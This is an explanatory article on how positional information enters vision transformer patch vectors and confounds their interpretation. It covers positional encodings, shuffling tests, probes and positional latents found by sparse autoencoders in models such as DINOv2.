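# Position as a confound in interpreting vision transformer patch features

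## What does a patch vector hold besides the content of the patch?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, called its patch vector. Interpretability researchers study a trained network's internal numbers to work out what it computes. In a ViT, they search patch vectors for signs of visual concepts such as fur, wheels or sky. But a patch vector also reflects where in the image the patch lies. Two patches from the top row can have similar vectors even when they show different things, so a researcher who overlooks position may mistake a "top row" signal for a "sky" signal.

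### From an image to 196 vectors

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) built the vision transformer by adapting an existing text architecture with as few changes as possible. The model receives a sequence of image patches instead of a sequence of words. ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size, with patches 16 pixels on a side, so a 224 × 224 image gives it 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 768 numbers. The model multiplies these by a trained matrix, the same one for every patch, to get a vector that also has 768 numbers (the equal lengths are a coincidence of this model size). At this stage, the vector depends only on the pixels inside the patch.

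The model then puts a class token in front of the 196 patch vectors. This extra vector belongs to no patch, and the classifier uses its final state. All 197 vectors, or tokens, pass through 12 blocks, and each block has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. Three trained matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot products of a token's query with every token's key give a set of scores, which softmax turns into weights that sum to one. The token then receives the weighted sum of all the values. ViT-B/16 does this in 12 parallel "heads" of 64 dimensions each. The second part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token separately.

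The attention and MLP parts of each layer add their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. At any depth, the vector therefore equals the token's original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They wrote about language models, but vision transformers have the same structure. Anything added to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, including whatever the model adds at the start to mark a patch's position.

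### Why the model needs a positional signal, and two ways to supply one

Attention by itself ignores order. To see why, stack the patch vectors as the rows of a matrix X and shuffle the rows with a permutation matrix P. The queries, keys and values undergo the same shuffle and become PQ, PK and PV. The table of scores QKᵀ becomes PQKᵀPᵀ, which holds the same scores with rows and columns rearranged. Softmax works within each row, so the rearrangement passes straight through it. On multiplication by PV the product PᵀP in the middle cancels, and the result is

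Attn(PX) = P · Attn(X).

*Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) sets out this proof for a single attention layer. The MLP processes each token separately, so a whole block has the same property, and *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends it by induction to a network of any depth. If you shuffle the 196 patches of a photograph, each patch gets exactly the vector it would have had in the intact photograph. The class token's vector does not change, so a portrait rearranged to put the mouth above the eyes gets the same classification as the original. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 without a positional signal, which they called a "bag of patches". On an ImageNet test with five labelled examples per class, it reached 61.4% accuracy, against 64.2% for the standard model with a positional signal. The contents of the patches evidently account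 for most of the accuracy, though their arrangement adds some.

The standard signal is the absolute positional embedding (APE). Before the first block, the model adds to each patch vector a second vector E(p) that belongs to the patch's place p in the grid:

x′(p) = x(p) + E(p).

The position vector E(p) is the same for every image. Some models compute it from sines and cosines of the row and column. *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer* (Heo, Park and colleagues, 2024) notes that models more often learn it during training. In the original ViT, the learned vectors start with no information about the two-dimensional layout. After training, neighbouring positions have similar vectors, and so do positions in the same row or column. The model adds E(p) to the content vector, so the same 768 numbers hold both content and position.

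Rotary positional encoding (RoPE) leaves the patch vectors alone and acts inside attention, in every block. It groups the 64 coordinates of a head's query into 32 pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and turns the point by an angle proportional to the patch's row (for half of the planes) or its column (for the other half). The keys get the same treatment. If q and k are the query and key in one plane, written as complex numbers, and the patches lie in columns n and m, that plane contributes

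Re[q k* e^{i(n−m)θ}]

to the score, where θ is the angle per column and k* is the complex conjugate of k. Only the difference n − m appears. A query in column 2 and a key in column 5 therefore stand in the same relation as a query in column 9 and a key in column 12. Heo and colleagues also propose a version in which each plane's angle combines row and column, because separate row and column planes represent diagonal directions badly.

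RoPE has become common in recent models. *DINOv3* (2025), which reports on a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on unlabelled images, lists it in place of the learned embeddings used in the model's predecessor, DINOv2. Patch vectors in RoPE models still hold absolute position, even though RoPE encodes only offsets between patches. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) traces this information to the edge of the image. A patch in the leftmost column, for example, has no neighbours to its left, and attention can respond to such differences.

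### What researchers do with patch vectors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units of a large dictionary. Each unit, or latent, has an activation on every patch and a direction in the residual stream, and training balances reconstruction error against a penalty on non-zero activations, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes. Researchers typically name a latent after what is shown in the patches where it activates most strongly, but the directions are only candidates for features of the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point about such dictionaries in general.

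A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property from internal vectors, such as whether a patch shows sky or which of the 14 rows it is in. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information in a form a simple model can read. As Mannes and colleagues stress, a probe's success doesn't show where the information came from or whether the vision model uses it.

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, is a heatmap that rates how much each patch contributed to an output, such as the score for "dog". *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) repeats a common complaint that these maps mark broad regions of the image without making clear which visual pattern in the region matters.

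All of these methods assign a number to a patch, and people tend to explain that number by what the patch shows. The patch's position is an equally available explanation, and defining the part of a patch vector that varies with position helps us weigh the two.

### Splitting a patch vector into parts

Let x(n,p) be the patch vector at place p in image n, at some fixed layer. One can always write

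x(n,p) = μ + a(p) + s(n) + r(n,p).

Here μ is the mean over all images and all places. The positional component, a(p), is the mean vector at place p over many images, minus μ. It is the part of a patch vector that depends on the place in the grid and is the same for every image. The term s(n) is the mean vector of image n over all its places, minus μ, and r(n,p) is whatever is left. Song and Zhong (2023) introduced this split for language models in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, with text sequences in place of images, and modelled it on two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA). *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* applies it to vision transformers but combines s(n) and r(n,p) into a single "content residual".

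A small example shows the arithmetic. Take two images, two places (top and bottom) and vectors with two coordinates.

| Image and place | x(n,p) | μ | a(p) | s(n) | r(n,p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1, top | (6, 2) | (3, 3) | (2, −2) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Image 1, bottom | (2, 4) | (3, 3) | (−2, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Image 2, top | (4, 0) | (3, 3) | (2, −2) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Image 2, bottom | (0, 6) | (3, 3) | (−2, 2) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |

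The four vectors average to (3, 3). The two top vectors average to (5, 1), so a(top) = (5, 1) − (3, 3) = (2, −2). The two vectors of image 1 average to (4, 3), so s(1) = (4, 3) − (3, 3) = (1, 0). For the top patch of image 1, that leaves r = (6, 2) − (3, 3) − (2, −2) − (1, 0) = (0, 1).

Because of how the averages are taken, the variation divides among the terms without overlap. The squared distances of the four vectors from μ are 10, 2, 10 and 18, a total of 40. The positional component accounts for 4 × 8 = 32 of that, and s and r account for 4 each. So 80% of the variation in this tiny dataset is positional. Sorting the four vectors into two groups by similarity would produce a "top" group and a "bottom" group, whatever the images showed.

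This split can be computed for any set of vectors, so it does not imply that the network itself stores place and content separately. The term a(p) also does not capture every effect of place. Although r(n,p) averages to zero at each place, it may still vary more at the centre of the grid than at the corners.

### Two causes behind one average

Suppose both images in the example are landscapes with sky at the top. Then a(top) = (2, −2) could arise in two ways. The positional encoding might shift every top patch by that amount, whatever the patch shows. Or the model might give sky patches such vectors wherever they occur, and the sky happens to be at the top in both images. The four vectors are the same in either case, so averaging them can't distinguish the two explanations.

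In real photographs, sky tends to be at the top and ground at the bottom, and people put the object they care about near the centre. A model with no positional signal would therefore still show a non-zero a(p) on ordinary photographs. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* notes, in a remark on its theorem, that the statistics of the content may vary by position even when the architecture cannot distinguish positions.

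Isolating the first cause requires images that look alike everywhere. *What DINO saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) used 100 electron-microscope images of materials, mostly flat cross-sections with no preferred direction, so that skies and sunsets would not skew the result. A linear regression on the patch vectors of a small DINOv2 model recovered a patch's horizontal and vertical coordinates with an R² of 0.86 (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean). On white noise, which has no meaningful content, R² was 0.89, so this positional information must come from the model. The amount varies greatly between models, though. For a ViT trained on ImageNet labels, R² on the microscope images was only 0.07.

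The second cause appears in the same work. Pawlowsky and colleagues retrained DINOv2 with a position encoding that depends only on the distance between patches and wraps around at the borders, so it cannot mark absolute positions. On a photograph of a dog, the new features still changed from top to bottom. The researchers attributed this to the photograph's depth of field, which made the focus vary with height in the image.

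Another way to separate the effects of content and position is to move the content. *Denoising Vision Transformers* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) splits a ViT's output into a content term, a position term and an interaction term. It fits these terms to many random crops and flips of one image, so that the same object appears at different positions in the grid.

### Position as a confound

A confound is a third variable linked to both the property being studied and the measurement. It can make the two correlate even when neither directly affects the other. In research on patch vectors, the property is a visual concept, the measurement is a latent's activation, a probe's output, or a heatmap value, and the confound is the patch's position in the grid.

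If a researcher trains an SAE on holiday photographs and finds a latent whose fifty strongest activations all fall on sky, the latent may represent sky, or it may respond to the top row of patches whatever they show, since that row is nearly all sky in these photographs. More holiday photographs would not distinguish the two explanations, because their sky would be in the same place. The researcher needs images in which sky and the top row are separate, such as an interior with a ceiling along the top, or a view in which the sky shows through a low window. A latent for the top row would activate on the ceiling, whereas a latent for sky would activate on the sky in the window.

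A latent could also respond to both content and position. A plain blue patch is more likely to be sky near the top of a photograph and water near the bottom. A model that combined colour with position would therefore be right more often than one that used colour alone, and its latent for sky would depend on position because position helps identify sky.

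## How does position enter patch vectors, and how far does it survive?

To see what position contributes by itself, Yang and colleagues (2024) fed a trained DINOv2 an input of all zeros. Every patch then had the same content, so only the positional embeddings distinguished the patch vectors. The output still varied across the grid, and it closely resembled a pattern they had noticed in DINOv2's features for ordinary photographs. They called such patterns artefacts because nothing in the photographs corresponded to them.

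Two further checks also linked the artefacts to position. The feature maps of a DINOv2 trained without positional embeddings lacked them. In a video, the artefacts stayed in roughly the same places in the frame even though the scene changed a great deal. They appeared in models of every size from ViT-small to ViT-large and in almost every layer, as broad, smooth patterns in early layers and finer ones in later layers.

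All of these comparisons rely on the eye. The researchers reduced each patch vector to three numbers, displayed them as red, green and blue, and looked at the resulting pictures. To put a figure on the effect, they used their split of the output into a content term f, a position term g and an interaction term h:

ViT(x) ≈ f(x) + g(position) + h(x, position).

The term g resembles the positional component a(p), but the usual composition of photographs affects it less because Yang and colleagues fitted it to 768 crops and flips of a single image. They also penalised large values of h during training, so that f and g would account for as much of the output as possible.

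Yang and colleagues then used the maximal information coefficient (MIC) to measure how strongly the features depend on position in 100 ImageNet images. To calculate the MIC between one number in a patch vector and the patch's column, the two are plotted against each other and the plot is divided by grids of different coarseness. Each grid gives a measure of how much knowing the number reduces uncertainty about the column. The MIC is the largest of these results, scaled so that 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one, whether or not the relation is a straight line. They took the highest MIC of any number in the vector, did the same for rows, and averaged the two.

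| Model | Raw features | Position term g | Content term f |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| DeiT-III (trained on image labels) | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| CLIP (trained to match images with captions) | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

In DINOv2 and DeiT-III, the content term depends much less on position than the raw features do. In CLIP, the dependence was already weak in the raw features and hardly fell. The measure uses only the component of each vector that depends most on position, so it misses positional information spread thinly across many components. It also uses ordinary photographs, whose content varies with height in the image, so the 0.22 that remains in DINOv2's content term may not come from the positional embedding.

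### Artefacts with other causes

Yang and colleagues traced the artefacts in all their models to positional embeddings, but Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* that the embeddings alone are unlikely to explain the artefacts fully. Their method trains a copy of an existing model to reproduce a cleaned version of that model's features. The copy has extra "register" tokens, which take part in attention but are discarded at the end. The researchers varied the number of registers from 0 to 16, with the copy's positional embeddings either fixed or free to change. Freeing the embeddings helped, but less so as the number of registers grew.

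That evidence is indirect, since a register might absorb an artefact that the embedding caused. The comparison of models is more persuasive. Yang and colleagues' denoiser assumes that part of the artefact is the same in every image. It worked well on DINOv2, but Chen and colleagues found that it did little for several versions of CLIP. This fits the low MIC for CLIP in the table. CLIP's features contain artefacts, but most do not seem to be tied to fixed places in the grid.

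Positional patterns are easy to confuse with a separate anomaly, in which some vision transformers give a few patches in dull background areas very long vectors. Pawlowsky and colleagues recount that earlier work attributed these high-norm tokens to the model reusing background patches for its own computations. These outliers follow the background, so their location changes with the image, whereas a positional pattern covers the whole grid and stays in place. Yang and colleagues found positional patterns in small and base-size models that had no extremely long vectors.

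Vector length is an unreliable sign of artefacts. Chen and colleagues found that artefact patches had longer vectors than their neighbours in DINOv2 and in one CLIP variant, DFN-CLIP, but shorter ones in OpenAI's original CLIP and in OpenCLIP. Determining whether an unusual patch vector reflects position requires a direct test for position.

### Shuffling the patches

In *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, Mannes (2026) proposed a test called random permutation at inference (RPI). The model splits a photograph into patches and embeds them as usual. Before the first block, the researcher shuffles the embedded patches but leaves the positional signal in place. In a model with an absolute positional embedding (APE), the top-left position still receives its own position vector, but its content now comes from a random part of the photograph.

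Over many images and shuffles, every place receives the same mixture of sky, ground and fur, so the usual composition of photographs cannot create differences between places. If the average vector in the top row still differs from the average vector in the bottom row, the positional signal must be responsible. RPI therefore separates the effects of position and composition, which an average over ordinary photographs combines.

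Mannes paired RPI with a measure called the spatial similarity–distance correlation (SSDC), which shows whether patches that lie close together have similar vectors. The calculation goes as follows:

1. For every pair of patches i and j, compute the cosine similarity S(i,j) of their vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A grid of 196 patches has 19,110 pairs.
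2. For every pair, compute the distance D(i,j) on the grid, as the number of rows between the patches plus the number of columns.
3. Rank the pairs by similarity, rank them again by closeness, and correlate the two rankings.

SSDC = ρ(S, −D), where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation over all pairs. Suppose three patches A, B and C lie in a row, with A and C each one step from B and two steps from each other. If the similarities are 0.9 for AB, 0.8 for BC and 0.3 for AC, the SSDC is 0.87. It falls short of 1 only because AB and BC are equally close but not equally similar. If the similarities were instead 0.8 for AB, 0.3 for BC and 0.9 for AC, the SSDC would be −0.87.

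SSDC means little without the shuffle, because neighbouring patches of a photograph tend to look alike and so have similar vectors even in an untrained network. Mannes computed SSDC for untrained models with no positional signal, and they scored between 0.57 and 0.64 on intact photographs.

Mannes then trained small vision transformers, with about 22 million parameters, on 100 ImageNet classes. Under RPI, the SSDC of models without a positional signal fell to nearly zero in every layer, while models with learned, sinusoidal or rotary encodings kept a substantial part of theirs. Models that had positional embeddings but were trained on patches reshuffled at every step also scored near zero. A positional signal is evidently not enough to produce a grid-like layout. Neighbouring places must also hold neighbouring parts of the image during training, or training does not push the model to represent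 those places similarly.

Mannes treats SSDC under RPI as an indicator rather than a clean separation of position from content. Shuffled photographs are unlike the images the model was trained on, and the effects that depend jointly on content and position (h in the formula above) may differ between shuffled and intact images.

### How position fades with depth

Mannes and colleagues later applied both tools to large pretrained models. In four ViT-B models with an APE, the grid-like layout was present from the start. In one of them, trained on image labels, SSDC under RPI had reached 93% of its peak by the input to block 2, the third of twelve. When the researchers removed the APE, SSDC stayed below 0.03 at every block, so these models had no other source of position.

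The early layers do more than pass the embedding along. In the same label-trained model, the researchers ran each photograph once intact and once shuffled, then copied the first MLP's output from the intact run into the shuffled one. This restored 80–83% of the final-block SSDC that shuffling had removed. An output copied from a different photograph worked equally well, which rules out image content as the explanation. An output with its positions scrambled restored much less.

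To measure how precisely position can still be read, Mannes and colleagues trained a linear probe at each block to identify a patch's exact place among 196. Guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. The table gives the probe's accuracy, in per cent, on the vectors entering selected blocks under RPI. "Supervised" is the label-trained model above. AugReg also learned from labels, with a training recipe built around data augmentation and regularisation. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, learned without labels. SAM is an image classifier trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, and is unrelated to the Segment Anything model, which is also called SAM.

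| Model | Block 0 | Block 2 | Block 4 | Block 6 | Block 8 | Block 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.1 | 44.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| AugReg | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 86.3 | 66.9 | 35.3 |
| DINO | 69.2 | 96.6 | 90.1 | 79.7 | 72.9 | 68.8 |
| SAM | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 91.3 |

By block 2, a probe can recover a patch's exact position almost perfectly in all four models. At block 11, its accuracy ranges from 8.1% to 91.3%, although the models have the same size, patch grid and type of position encoding. The lowest figure is still about sixteen times chance. Small differences between entries mean little because the probe's training affects them. In another run with a different rule for choosing the final probe, DINO scored 99.9% at block 2 instead of 96.6%.

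Three of the four models in the table learned from labels, and they include both the lowest score and the highest. This complicates the common generalisation that models trained without labels keep more position in their output. Pawlowsky and colleagues did find more position in the output of such models than in most models trained with labels. In *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, a supervised ViT and DINOv2 both ended near 20%, but DINOv2 kept position readable for longer in the middle layers.

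### Readable position and grid-like position

A probe can recover a patch's position even when the patch vectors have no grid-like layout. Mannes and colleagues showed this by giving each position the embedding vector of another position, using the same permutation for every image. At block 2, the exact-position probe still scored 99.9–100% in all four models, but SSDC fell from 0.47–0.76 to 0.01 or less.

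It is like renumbering the houses in a street at random. Each number still identifies one house, but houses with consecutive numbers are no longer near each other. The probe needs only a distinct, constant label for each place, whereas SSDC depends on neighbouring places having similar labels.

SSDC can also be high when a probe often fails to identify a patch's exact position. At block 4 of a DINOv3 ViT-B, SSDC under RPI was 0.95, close to its maximum, but a probe identified the exact position of only 31.9% of patches. The vectors follow the grid closely, but those at neighbouring positions are too similar for the probe to distinguish.

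The two properties can mislead researchers in different ways. Clustering patch vectors by similarity produces a "top of the image" group only if patches in the top rows have similar vectors. A probe trained to find sky can use any code for position that stays the same across images, even if neighboring positions have dissimilar codes. So a low score on one measure doesn't rule out the problem that the other would reveal.

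### DINOv2 reduces position to two dimensions

The difference between exact and approximate position helps explain what happens in DINOv2. Fel, Wang and colleagues (*Into the Rabbit Hull*, 2025) collected patch vectors from a million ImageNet images at every layer of a base-size DINOv2. They derived a vector for each position in two ways, by averaging the patch vectors there over all the images and by taking the weights of a linear classifier trained to identify the position. The results were very similar.

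The classifier identified a patch's exact position almost perfectly in early layers and could still identify it up to about layer 8, after which accuracy collapsed. Meanwhile, the 256 position vectors, one for each position in this model's 16 × 16 grid, spanned fewer and fewer dimensions. By the last layers they lay close to a two-dimensional sheet.

When position vectors span many dimensions, the vector for each place can be far from all the others, and a classifier can tell any two apart. When they lie on a flat sheet, the vectors for neighbouring places are close together, and variation in image content is enough to blur them. The sheet still preserves a patch's approximate row and column. Fel and colleagues compare the change to two ways brains can encode information, using cells that each respond to a particular location or cells that each track a continuous coordinate.

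Two other results fit this account. Pawlowsky and colleagues found that a regression on DINOv2's patch vectors predicted the horizontal and vertical coordinates with about the same accuracy at every depth, even though the exact position became harder to read in deeper layers. According to *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition*, DINOv2 keeps a two-dimensional layout through its layers, while a supervised ViT's layout shrinks to nearly one dimension by the middle of the network.

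Fel and colleagues took the patch vectors of a single image from DINOv2's final layer and ranked the directions in which they vary by strength. The directions that matched position usually ranked around third to fifth. When the researchers removed these positional directions, feature maps still changed smoothly across the image and followed the outlines of objects. A smooth feature map is therefore not in itself a sign of position, since neighbouring patches often belong to the same object.

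Position can also reappear after it seems to be lost. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces it through systems that pass a vision transformer's output to a language model. Linear classifiers could recover a patch's row and column from the early layers of the vision transformers, but much less well from the final ones. The connector between the two networks kept strong signals for the four corners of the image. Inside the language model, position was hard to recover at first but became much easier, peaking around layer 12 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA and around layer 7 in InternVL3.5-8B. The corner signals seem to be enough for the language model to infer roughly where each row of patches ends.

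### Position in models with rotary encoding

With rotary positional encoding (RoPE), the vectors that enter the first block contain no positional signal, and any such signal must arise through attention. RoPE does not rotate the value vectors, so position can affect only the attention weights between patches.

Mannes and colleagues observed this by comparing two models with the same training recipe and nearly the same accuracy. In DeiT-III, which has an APE, SSDC rose from 0.57 at the input to block 0 to 0.84 in the middle of the network, then fell to 0.38 by block 11. In the RoPE model, it began at 0.03 and rose to 0.46. Across the four RoPE models in the study, SSDC had reached 68–100% of its peak by block 4. When the researchers removed every rotation, SSDC at block 4 fell to between 0.011 and 0.018, and probes for row and column did no better than chance.

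To test whether absolute position in these models comes from the edge of the image, the researchers compared patches at different distances from the edge. At block 4, probes predicted the correct row or column for 95–100% of patches at the edge but only 14–56% at the centre. Chance is 7.1%, and accuracy fell steadily from edge to centre.

A simple case suggests how an edge can provide a reference point. If an attention head draws mainly on the patch immediately to the left, then for patches in the leftmost column it has to draw on other patches instead, so its output there differs from its output elsewhere. In the next block, a patch in the second column can pick up this difference from its left neighbour. Over several blocks, this would carry information about the edge inward and weaken it on the way, which matches the drop in accuracy towards the centre.

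The class token and the register tokens are another possible source of position information, because RoPE does not rotate them. In the attention score, Re[q k* e^{i(n−m)θ}], an unrotated key acts as if it were at m = 0, so the score depends on n, the absolute column of the querying patch. Mannes and colleagues tested this by preventing patches from attending to these tokens in any block. Probe accuracy at the edge remained high, at 72–91%, so the edge can act as a reference without these tokens. But the tokens do contribute, since blocking attention to them lowered the block-4 SSDC of the DINOv3 model, which has four registers, from 0.95 to 0.19.

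Even a single attention layer with RoPE can produce absolute coordinates. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained one small layer to output the coordinates of every place in a 32 × 32 grid filled with fixed random values. The layer failed without positional encoding, so its success with RoPE did not come from memorising which random value belonged to which place.

RoPE acts in every block, so a model can recover position that it lost earlier. Mannes and colleagues switched off all rotations in blocks 0 to 5, restored them from block 6 onward, and measured how much of the grid-like layout had returned by block 11. On a scale where 0 is the SSDC with all rotations off and 1 is that of the intact model, the four models recovered 0.50 to 0.71. Less of the layout returned after longer interruptions. One ViT-B recovered 0.71 with rotations off in blocks 0 to 5, but only 0.28 with them off in blocks 0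 to 8.

Most of the recovery that the researchers could attribute to particular attention heads involved either rows or columns. In the same ViT-B, keeping one head's rotations off during the recovery lowered row accuracy by 5.2 percentage points and column accuracy by 0.1. The APE models showed no comparable recovery. When the researchers deleted the main positional signals at block 2 by switching off a few latents of a sparse autoencoder, neither SSDC nor the exact-position probe returned to near normal in later blocks.

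In a model trained with both encodings, the embedding supplied the spatial layout in early blocks and the rotations supplied it in later ones. With the rotations turned off, SSDC stayed near normal through block 6, then fell to 0.09 by block 11, compared with 0.43 in the intact model. With the embedding removed, SSDC stayed near zero until block 3, then rose to 0.42.

### Differences between models, layers and encodings

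The position encoding largely determines where in the network position appears, but not how much is left at the end. When Pawlowsky and colleagues ran their coordinate regression on microscope images, R² was 0.97 for a small DINOv3 model and 0.09 for EVA02, though both use RoPE. Models with learned position embeddings differed almost as widely, with CLIP scoring 0.12, far below DINOv2.

Training probably accounts for much of this spread, though nobody has yet isolated which part of training is responsible. Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, scored 0.77 even though it learned from labelled outlines. Pawlowsky and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to its earlier training without labels or to its task, which depends on location.

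The effect of depth also differs between models. In DINOv2, most of the individual numbers in a patch vector become less positional towards the output, though a few remain strongly positional. In DINOv3, the numbers become more positional. Moving to a later layer to avoid position may therefore reduce the problem in one model and increase it in another. To judge whether position could explain a particular latent or heatmap, researchers have to measure position in the same model and at the same layer.

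## How does position show up among the latents of a sparse autoencoder?

Researchers usually hope to match each latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to something visible in the image. Some latents instead track the patch's position in the grid, and the way SAEs are trained makes some of these latents almost inevitable. Researchers therefore need to know how common they are and how to spot them.

### Why SAEs learn positional latents

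Many recent SAEs use the top-k design that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models. For a patch vector x, the SAE computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The encoder matrix W_enc gives every latent a score. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec holds one direction per latent, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active directions, weighted by their activations, plus a learned bias b. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². The limit k replaces the penalty on non-zero activations that other SAEs use.

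The bias is the same for every patch, so it can represent μ, the average over all images and positions, but not the positional component a(p), which changes across the grid. Unless some latents represent a(p), this component adds to the reconstruction error on patches in every image.

A positional latent can reduce the average error more than a latent for an object because it is active on more patches. As a rough calculation, if the latents' directions are at right angles, a latent that contributes a component of length c on a fraction f of all patches lowers the average squared error by f × c². Suppose a latent for dogs' ears contributes a component of length 10 on 0.1% of patches. It lowers the error by 0.001 × 10² = 0.1. A latent for the left side of the image might contribute a component of length only 2, but on 25% of patches, which lowers the error by 0.25 × 2² = 1, ten times as much.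 However, the positional latent takes up one of the k slots on those patches, so it helps only where it reduces the error more than the latent it displaces.

A penalty on activations does little to change this. If each activation z adds λz to the loss, the best activation for a component of length c is c − λ/2, which lowers the loss by (c − λ/2)² each time. The latent is worth using whenever c is greater than λ/2, however often that happens.

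Interpretability researchers call latents that fire on a large share of tokens "dense". Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents are a by-product of training, as some suspected. They trained an SAE on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, a language model, and deleted from the model's activations the directions of all latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. A new SAE trained on what was left learned far fewer dense latents. Deleting the directions of an equal number of rarer latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents reflected something in the activations. Many dense latents in that layer have nothing to do with position, so the experiment is evidence about dense latents in general, not positional ones in particular.

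In the language model GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the densest latents track how far along the text a token is and are active on roughly 30–40% of tokens. Sun and colleagues suggest this happens because position is relevant to nearly every prediction a language model makes, so the model may keep it in a fixed direction of every token's vector.

Sun and colleagues found that most dense latents also have a partner that points in nearly the opposite direction, especially those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. Activations in these SAEs cannot be negative, so a scale that runs both ways from a middle value, such as left to right, takes two latents, one for each side.

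### Footprints in DINOv2

Fel and colleagues looked for such latents in a base-size DINOv2 with four register tokens. Each image gives 261 tokens: 256 patches in a 16 × 16 grid, the class token and the four registers. They trained an SAE with 32,000 latents, eight of them active per token, on 1.4 million ImageNet images. Its reconstructions account for more than 88% of the variation in the vectors. If all latents fired equally often, each would be active on 8 in 32,000 tokens, or 0.025%.

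To see where each latent fires, they computed its footprint, which is its average activation at each place over all N images:

ω(p) = (1/N) Σₙ z(n,p).

Here z(n,p) is the latent's activation on token p of image n. Dividing the footprint by its total gives shares q(p) that sum to one, and the entropy of these shares measures how widely the activation is spread:

H = −Σₚ q(p) log₂ q(p).

If a latent is equally active at m places and inactive elsewhere, each of those places has a share of 1/m and the entropy is log₂ m bits. For one column of 16 patches, the entropy is 16 × (1/16) × 4 = 4 bits.

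| Where the latent is active | Number of tokens | Footprint entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All patches | 256 | 8 bits |
| Left half of the grid | 128 | 7 bits |
| One column or one row | 16 | 4 bits |
| The four registers | 4 | 2 bits |
| The class token | 1 | 0 bits |

Most of the 32,000 latents have high entropy, meaning they aren't strongly tied to any position. Among the low-entropy latents, Fel and colleagues describe "left-only" and "bottom-only" ones that are active in a narrow region of the grid. One latent fires in every image, but only on the class token. Fel and colleagues connect this latent with the class token's own positional embedding and compare it to an identity document.

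Hundreds of other latents fire only on the registers. They also have low entropy but respond to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style. Their footprints are narrow because the model stores this kind of information in a few special tokens. A latent with a narrow footprint can therefore still represent content.

Fel and colleagues found three more positional latents in a different plot, which compares how often each latent fires with how strongly it fires when active. These three stood out because they fired across the whole dataset at fairly low strength. This matches the calculation above, which predicts that a positional latent makes a small contribution on a great many patches. One latent indicates that a patch is on the left of the grid, one that it is on the right and one that it is at the bottom. Left and right form the kind of opposed pair that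 Sun and colleagues found in language models. None of the three indicates the top, perhaps because a weak "bottom" activation already identifies the top.

Footprint entropy could easily miss latents as broad as these. A latent that covers the left half of the grid has an entropy of 7 bits out of a possible 8, close to that of a latent with no positional preference. Finding positional latents therefore requires checking firing rates as well as looking for narrow footprints.

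The labels "left", "right" and "bottom" also need some caution, because when several latents are active together on most tokens, an SAE can replace them with mixtures of one another and rebuild the activations equally well. Sun and colleagues warn that dense latents may therefore span the right subspace without lining up with the directions the model uses. In DINOv2's last layers, the position vectors lie close to a two-dimensional sheet, and many pairs of axes describe it equally well, so another SAE trained on the same vectors might learn diagonal axes.

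### Latents that tile the grid

Mannes and colleagues found a much finer set of positional latents near the start of the network. They trained one SAE for each of the four ViT-B models with an absolute positional embedding (APE) that the previous section compared: supervised, DINO, AugReg and SAM. Each SAE has 3,840 latents, 64 of them active per token, and learned from the vectors entering block 2 for 20,000 ImageNet images. The researchers then screened the latents as follows:

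1. For each of the 196 places in the grid, shortlist the latents whose average activation there most exceeds their average activation elsewhere.
2. Compute the row selectivity of each shortlisted latent, which is its average activation in its most active row divided by its average over the whole grid. Compute column selectivity in the same way.
3. For each place, keep the latent with the highest row selectivity and the latent with the highest column selectivity.

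A latent that is equally active everywhere has a selectivity of 1. If it is active in only one of 14 rows, its row selectivity is 14, and if its activity is spread evenly over two rows, its row selectivity is 7. The latents that passed the screen had an average selectivity of between 5.2 and 9.8, depending on the model and the axis.

Many places share the same latents, so the screen kept only 18 in DINO, 20 each in the supervised model and AugReg, and 24 in SAM. The supervised model has ten row latents and ten column latents. Nine of each cover a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns, and the bands follow one another in order across the grid. One latent gives the row band and another gives the column band, like the letters and numbers on a street map. The tenth of each ranked first only at scattered places.

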